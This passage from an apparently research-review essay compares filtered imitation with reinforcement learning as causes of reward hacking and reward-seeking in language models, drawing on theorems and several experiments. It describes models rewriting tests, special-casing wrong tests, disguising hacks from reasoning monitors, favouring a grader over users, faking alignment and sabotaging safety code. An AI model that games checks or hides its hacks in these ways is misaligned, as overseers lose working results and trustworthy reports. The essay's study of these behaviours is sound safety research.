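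The theorem relies on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute exactly and which a language model only loosely resembles. It also shows only that the budget permits a near-optimal policy, not that training would find one. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward from the designers, and the agent is capable enough to work that out.

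### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues generated conversations in which an RL agent wrote a teacher's lines and the pretrained language model Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and that score was the agent's reward. They built the agent so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. A constant penalty per token had worked badly, because it either prevented learning or stopped mattering once the agent found a good strategy.

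With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. It also replaced double line breaks with single ones, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence too but couldn't keep it up as reliably.

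A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. When they made the conversations longer without changing the budget, the 10-nat agent's teacher was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent's was silent more often. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

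The experiment confirms that RL can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward. Silence is the best way to earn this reward, but that isn't why it is simple. A teacher who says nothing is also very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward.

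### Whether the theorem reaches filtered imitation

Filtered imitation has an advantage here. One round of exact filtering avoids the problem because it limits how much any output's probability can increase. If the pretrained model switches to reward-seeking once in a million outputs and the filter accepts a quarter of samples, the filtered model switches at most four times in a million.

After ten such rounds, though, the limit no longer rules out a model that always makes the switch. Such a model would emerge only if the filter kept favouring it, as in the example of the rare opening.

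The two methods are harder to compare when a strategy waits for a new event. If the event never occurs during training, programs with and without this hidden rule produce the same samples and pass at the same rate, so filtering leaves the rule's small share of the prior unchanged. A policy-gradient run has no direct way to reinforce the rule either, because it learns only from attempts it has sampled. The agent in the theorem is more dangerous because it can plan for an event it has never encountered. Filtered imitation has an advantage here if RL is more likely to produce such an agent. This is premise 4, which the theorem doesn't address.

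Premise 1 has a problem under either method, because the imitator already gives some probability to behaviour that no trusted person would choose. Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator to deal with this. It collects every model of the people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the people is in the collection, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would.

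This would also strengthen filtered imitation. A filter that accepts 25% of samples could then make an action at most four times as likely as it is for the people being imitated, rather than four times as likely as it is under an uncertain model of them. In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that an agent with this restraint might lose some of its potential for superhuman performance.

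### The case for imitation as the source of ability

The strongest case for premise 4 builds on Byrnes's distinction between models that get their abilities by imitating people and those that get them by searching for actions that bring about an outcome. An imitator also copies the limits people observe when they pursue a goal, whereas a system that selects actions for their consequences has no reason to keep those limits unless they help bring about the outcome. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that future AI will differ from today's language models in this respect and will pursue its goals with indifference to whether people live or die.

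Byrnes thinks language models owe most of their abilities to imitation. He estimates that even if RL with checkable rewards uses half of the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns, because a long attempt provides little information beyond whether it passed or failed. He also points out that current models' written reasoning still looks mostly like human language, although RL on final answers does nothing to keep it readable. His example of pure imitation going wrong is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL training. It behaved badly in recognisably human ways, whereas he associates the relentless pursuit of a score with RL.

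One reader objected that information is a poor measure of influence. Knowing what every bakery is famous for takes a lot of information but hardly affects a model's safety. A change to its goals or general methods of reasoning might take very little information and matter far more. The reader also noted that the pretraining text includes ruthless people and invented aliens, so if RL amplifies some mixture of its elements, the result might not resemble anyone. Byrnes accepted most of this. The small share of information from RL therefore explains why models still seem human, but it doesn't limit how much RL can change their goals.

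Byrnes classifies training by where the behaviour originally came from. If one company trains a model with RL and another fine-tunes its own model on the first model's published reasoning, he counts the second model as a product of RL too, even though the second company only used imitation. This applies to much of current practice, where developers filter answers from RL-trained models and train models to imitate them. On his account, a model trained this way could inherit score-seeking habits from its teacher, so imitation alone would be no reason to trust it.

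*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that the pretraining text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a model that RL has made superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would behave. A model that became superintelligent through filtering would have to do the same. Marks and colleagues are similarly uncertain about much longer post-training. They think reusing a human-like persona is often the easiest way for a network to fit its training data, and they saw no sign that this account predicted behaviour less well as post-training grew during 2025. But they also say that more post-training gives a network more opportunity to develop goals of its own.

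### Curated data and the need for reinforcement learning

Some supporters of supervised training think developers should stop using RL for alignment. In one version of the proposal, developers would label a very large set of examples as good or bad behaviour, train a model on both kinds, and then ask it only for the good kind. Supporters argue that RL rewards a model for exploiting the rater's mistakes, while supervised training gives it no incentive to look for them. If 99% of a supervised model's examples are good, they reason, it should behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations.

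This reasoning fits a fixed collection of examples better than it fits filtered imitation. When a model writes its own examples, a hack that passes the filter can become more common in the next round, so the 1% can grow. Another critic added that training on examples chosen because human raters like them could teach a model to flatter people, as RLHF can.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested a form of the proposal, which they call safety pretraining, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After the usual safety fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a model with ordinary pretraining. Further fine-tuning on harmless text raised these rates to 23.0% and 38.8% respectively. The curated data helped, but much of the protection still disappeared. These tests measured harmful answers, so they can't show whether either model became more goal-directed.

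A defender of RL replied that it only reinforces good behaviour the model has already produced. The model doesn't observe its reward while it works, and on this view it would start planning to maximise that reward only if it were intelligent and self-aware enough and had trained for long enough. The danger Byrnes describes would still be possible, but it would depend on the length and kind of training.

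Byrnes objects to giving up RL because it may be the only way to build very capable systems. He expects companies to keep trying to build an AI that can invent an original business and run it for years without help. Nobody can collect examples of businesses that no one has thought of yet, so the AI would have to learn by trial and error. The proposal's defender answered that developers could first build assistants for company founders and learn from the records, or train a model that generalised well enough from easier tasks.

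Tasks that definitely need RL are hard to find. Byrnes suggested a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could quickly build a superhuman player without RL. Another participant pointed out that an old chess program with edited rules would probably work, since it searches through moves and needs no training. Byrnes conceded the point and thought a modified Go would have been a better example. Even so, Chaudhry's model learned much less from one round of filtering than from GRPO with the same number of samples, so a developer who avoids RL may have to accept a weaker model.

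Repeated filtering might make up some of the difference. But Byrnes's claim covers any method that does what RL does, and Douglas and colleagues' theorem suggests that enough rounds of filtering would do that. In the card game, the model that wins almost every time has learned to commit to a three-step plan, and it learned this entirely by imitating its own successes.

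## Experiments on reward hacking after filtered imitation and after reinforcement learning

The calculations so far treat each output as a single item that passes or fails. But current models often write both reasoning and a final answer. A filter that runs tests checks only the answer, while imitation trains the model on both. A model trained entirely on honest answers can therefore still learn from the reasoning to think about cheating, and in at least one experiment this seems to have made it cheat more.

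### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct solution fails the wrong test, so a model can pass every test only by adding a special case for that test's input. The researchers used a system prompt (instructions given before the task) to tell the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. With this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.

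The researchers then built a training set without any hacks. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any hacks that remained. Another language model did most of the judging. The final set had only 146 answers, so the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers, both with and without the system prompt in the training examples. After training with the prompt, the model hacked less on new problems of the same kind. After training without it, the model hacked significantly more than before, although every answer it had imitated was honest.

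The reasoning in the training set may explain this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, and then wrote the correct function. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. The researchers judged seven of ten randomly drawn answers innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

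A hypothetical example shows how training on honest answers could increase hacking. Suppose that, without the system prompt, a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers. It hacks in 20% of those answers and 2% of the rest, or 3.8% overall. Training then raises the share of answers with such thoughts to 50%. If nothing else changes, the model hacks 11% of the time. A perfect imitator would also learn that these thoughts always end in an honest answer, and would never hack. Hacking rises only if the network learns to think about the tests faster than it learns to reject the hack.

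This would also explain why hacking fell when the researchers kept the system prompt. With that prompt, the model presumably already thought about the tests often, so training mainly taught it to answer honestly. Results from other models fit the same pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

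Another possibility is that the answers contain a hidden statistical trace of the prompt, which only closely related models would pick up. The results from the other models suggest this can't be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest. A cleaner test would train on the code alone, or on the same code with rewritten reasoning. Readers suggested both tests, and one of the researchers agreed they would be valuable.

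The experiment is limited evidence about filtered imitation because it changed the prompt between sampling and training. Developers normally use the same prompt for both, and in that condition hacking fell. The 1/a bound also holds only for the prompt that produced the samples, and thoughts about passing tests may be far more common under a prompt that demands them. The researchers said that this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The risk applies more directly to developers who sample with special instructions and then train without them, a known way to make a model behave as if it always had the instructions.

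A developer could also filter answers by their reasoning. Suppose that 1,000 answers pass the tests and 20 of them are hacks, of which 18 announce the plan in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning removes those 18, and the share of hacks falls from 2% to 0.2%. The two remaining hacks give no warning in their reasoning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) mention a similar danger for RL in *SimHack*, that a monitor that forms part of the reward may teach a model to disguise its hacks. One round of exact filtering can only keep unannounced hacks that the model already writes, but many rounds can favour whatever the monitor misses, as a long RL run can.

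### A few hacks in the imitation data

GPT-4o-mini's training set was almost perfectly clean, which few developers could arrange. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies the more usual case, in which the filter lets some hacks through. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file that states the puzzle and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly how often the model hacks.

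The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. Fewer than 200 of the filtered attempts, about 1.2%, were hacks. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate this set and then ran GRPO on new puzzles with the proxy reward.

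The results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate the effects of the two stages.

| Training | Hacking rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| RL alone | Near zero |
| Imitation of the filtered attempts | Near zero |
| The same imitation, then RL | 96.3% |
| Imitation with all hacks removed, then RL | Near zero |

It took both stages to make this model hack routinely. Imitation gave it a small tendency to hack, which was hard to see afterwards, and RL amplified that tendency until hacking replaced honest solutions. When the hacks were removed from the imitation data, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly after the same RL run, the best result of any condition.

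A plausible reason is that RL can reinforce only what it samples. If 1.2% of the imitator's answers are hacks, the same rate as in its training data, 100 samples have a 70% chance of including at least one. For a model that hacks once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 0.1%. GRPO also gives large weights to rare successes. When one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.58 for each passing answer when six pass. If the smaller model learns to cheat on puzzles it can't solve, as o4-mini did, many of its hacks will be the only passing answers in their groups.

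The other models varied widely in how much they hacked. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack from RL alone, so imitating contaminated data isn't necessary for hacking. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked even after imitating the contaminated data, and two smaller models had hacking rates below 20%.

To test whether the resistant models had been exposed to too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 attempts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% during RL with all three datasets, and it did so sooner when the share of hacks was higher. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate settled at about 19% with the 5% dataset and between 45% and 52% with the other two.

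The imitation data also affected which hack a model used. After imitation and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from RL alone, left the test as it was and changed the target to a number it could reach. The comparison is confounded because the models are different, but it suggests that even a few demonstrations can teach a particular hack as well as a tendency to hack.

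The hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, the share of hacks among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any training to 38% after imitation and RL. The model copied expected results from the visible tests into its code, a different method from the one it had practised. A language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

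Khalifa and colleagues' experiment is evidence against treating imitation as a safe first step, but the models in it imitated answers from o4-mini, whereas the original safety argument is about a model that imitates its own filtered samples. Most of the untrained models seem to have hacked so rarely that their own filtered samples would have contained few hacks.

The effect of using further rounds of filtering in place of RL would have depended on how the failures were distributed. Suppose that the imitator tries to hack 1.2% of the time on every puzzle and solves each one honestly 40% of the time. One more round of exact filtering raises the share of hacks to 2.9%, and later rounds leave it there because every remaining answer passes. Now suppose that it still tries to hack 1.2% of the time, but otherwise always solves 40% of the puzzles and never solves the other 60%. Only hacks pass on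 the unsolvable puzzles, so after filtering an exact imitator would hack on all of them, or about 60% of the time overall. These figures leave out how the network generalises, but they show that removing RL wouldn't be enough to prevent hacking if the filter still accepts hacks on problems that the model can't solve.

### Reward-seeking during a reinforcement-learning run

A high hacking rate doesn't show whether a model hacks out of habit or to pursue a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a goal by changing what a model believes about its grader (the program or model that scores its work).

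Researchers made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. The copies should behave much the same if the model merely follows a habit, but differently if it tries to please its grader, since each copy would then adapt to the grader's supposed preference. This resembles testing for goal-directedness by blocking a system's usual method and observing what it does next.

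The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that trained for capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model promises its supervisor to be honest, and then can finish the work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the work, and 24% when it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The difference between the two conditions thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

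The early version wasn't especially honest. It broke its promise more often before reading any documents, and both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. During RL, the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences.

To check whether later models simply absorb any document better, the researchers also invented conflicts over trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The later models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and developers, the models' responses changed comparatively little or not at all.

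Learning to hack had a similar effect in a second model, gpt-oss-120b. The grader's supposed preference shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues provide stronger evidence about goals than a count of hacks does, because the two copies differ only in what they have been led to believe. Their evidence supports the worry that RL can produce models that pursue the score itself. But every version of o3 came from the same RL run, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitating filtered samples for equally long would have had the same effect. The researchers also say that reward-seeking can vary with the situation. A model may think about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

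Learning to hack can also change a model's behavior more broadly. Khalifa and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and sabotaged code meant for safety research. Imitation can have broad effects too. Models that learned by imitation to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people.

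### Whether selection explains both methods

A wish to please the grader may spread during RL even if nobody rewards it directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in RL make a trait more common. The aim is to let researchers compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about these pressures.

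The online essay *Physics of RL* suggests that diverse training is one such pressure. A trick for one programming task earns reward only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can succeed anywhere. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. A toy model can't show how diverse real training would have to be. But the reasoning doesn't seem to depend on negative examples or policy gradients, since developers who pool filtered answers from many environments also select for whatever succeeds in most of them.

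The connection is exact in a related theory. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. Let s(y) measure how strongly an output y shows some trait, and let ω(y) be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the same output always gets the same s, the average trait changes by

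ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

so a trait becomes more common when training favours the outputs that have it, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. (If the trait is a pattern inside the network, whose value for a given output can change during training, the equation has a second term.)

The derivation doesn't depend on using RL, so it also applies to filtered imitation. For one round of exact filtering, ω(y) = f(y)/a, where f(y) is the chance that y passes and a is the acceptance rate. The change is then Cov(f, s)/a, the same formula used earlier to find when repeated filtering with noisy tests stops helping. Selection therefore gives no general reason to expect fewer unwanted traits from either method.

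Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. They used GRPO to train it on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward for correct answers. Each question came with a user's suggestion that was right a fixed share of the time. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed nearly every wrong suggestion in later tests, even though the reward was not for agreement. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change.

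Filtering for correct answers should favour the same trait. Suppose a model follows the suggestion in half of its answers and works the problem out in the other half, and is right 50% of the time when it follows the suggestion and 30% of the time when it works the problem out. Of 100 answers, the filter keeps 25 that follow the suggestion and 15 that were worked out, so the share that follow the suggestion rises from 50% to 62.5%. If each round uses new questions and the model carries the tendency over to them, five rounds raise the share to about 93%.

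The Price equation is seriously limited as a forecasting tool because the researchers calculate ω by comparing the models before and after each step, so it measures how probabilities changed but not why. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the filter rejected every hack it could find, yet hacks became more common once the system prompt was removed. A calculation based only on the filter's verdicts would have predicted that hacks would become less common. The equation would still balance, because it would include whatever the network had learned from the reasoning.

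### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues wanted to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Forecasting this requires a model of how training on one problem affects the others, and they built one that learns from a few small RL runs. To develop and test it, they recorded 325 runs on programming problems in which the models being trained could exploit two loopholes.

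The hacking rate before training did not by itself determine when a model reached the onset of hacking in these runs. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and the timing varied even between repeated runs with identical settings.

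Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the neural network. For each problem, it records the chance that the model's answer is correct, a hack or something else. It samples answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier training runs. Under these rules, a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of possible onset times.

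Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset in eight unseen training set-ups for a four-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and it ranked the set-ups well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimates based on five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

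The researchers also used the simulator to search for an order of problems that would delay hacking, and real runs confirmed that training could continue 96.6% longer before hacking began. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. Drawing more answers per problem did too, as one would expect if a larger sample is more likely to contain the first hack.

SimHack's predictions depend on earlier runs in the same environment and on a hack detector, so it can't predict the use of a loophole that no model has yet used or hacks that the detector misses. The researchers fitted it only to RL. With exact filtering, its first step would be easy, since the new shares on each problem can be calculated from the old shares and the pass rates. The hard part would be the same as in RL, because imitating a hack on one problem can also change what the network does on another.

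### Comparisons at similar performance

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide an informative comparison of different versions of RL at similar performance. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a known loophole. The model could define its own test function, and the grader would accept any that ran without an error. They measured accuracy with separate, correct tests.

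| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hacking (%) | Hacking when told not to (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The first two columns show results from tests with the system prompt used in most of the training runs, which casts the model as a programmer. The last column shows results from tests with a prompt that forbids hacking.

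The model trained with ordinary GRPO hacked the reward in half of its answers, while the one trained with persona-preserving regularisation almost never did, and their accuracy was similar. At least in this environment, changing the RL method improved safety as much as anyone could expect from replacing RL with imitation.

Persona-preserving regularisation is also a KL penalty. The model learns the task under the programmer prompt, but the penalty compares it with the original model only without that prompt. Zhao and colleagues believe that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Preserving that character should let the model learn to program better while making it unlikely to try something the original model would almost never do. The ordinary KL penalty, applied under the programmer prompt, also stopped the hacking but prevented most of the learning.

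The accuracy figures warrant some caution because they varied by several points between runs, and under the default prompt ordinary GRPO didn't improve on the untrained model at all. That variation is far too small to explain the difference in hacking. But the experiment tested one small model with one loophole, so it shows only that this penalty worked in that setting.

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that it may exploit the loophole, then removing the instruction afterwards. Researchers hope the model will associate hacking with the instruction and stop when it is gone. The method worked poorly for Zhao and colleagues but nearly eliminated hacking at test time for Khalifa and colleagues. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the researchers removed a similar instruction before training instead of after it, and hacking rose. The timing of the removal can therefore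 determine whether the model learns to treat hacking as something to do on request or by default.

The same regulariser had a weaker effect on imitation. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model to copy demonstrations of hacking under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant, it hacked 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. With the regulariser, hacking fell to 10.7% under other prompts but rose to 74.2% under the training prompt. They suggest that the effect was weaker because demonstrations supply the hack directly, whereas an RL-trained model has to find a hack before the reward can reinforce it, so a penalty that makes hacks rare can prevent the first discovery. Filtered imitation of a model's own answers falls between the two, since the model has to produce the first hack itself, but every hack that passes the filter then becomes a demonstration.

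None of these experiments trains two copies of the same model, one by repeatedly filtering and imitating its own answers and the other by RL, until both do the task equally well. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) might offer such a comparison, since Denison and colleagues used both expert iteration (repeated rounds of filtered imitation) and PPO, an RL algorithm. But that work predates the long RL runs behind current reasoning models, where Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking.

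Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle would suit a modern version of the experiment because researchers can measure honest success and hacking separately. They could take a model that rarely hacks, train one copy with filtered imitation and another with reinforcement learning, using the same faulty test, and compare the copies at equal honest success. Comparing them at equal proxy reward would be misleading, since a copy that hacks can pass as many tests as one that solves the puzzles. They could then make the test file read-only. A copy that had only learned to rewrite the file would fail, while one that had learned to seek the reward might start changing the target instead.
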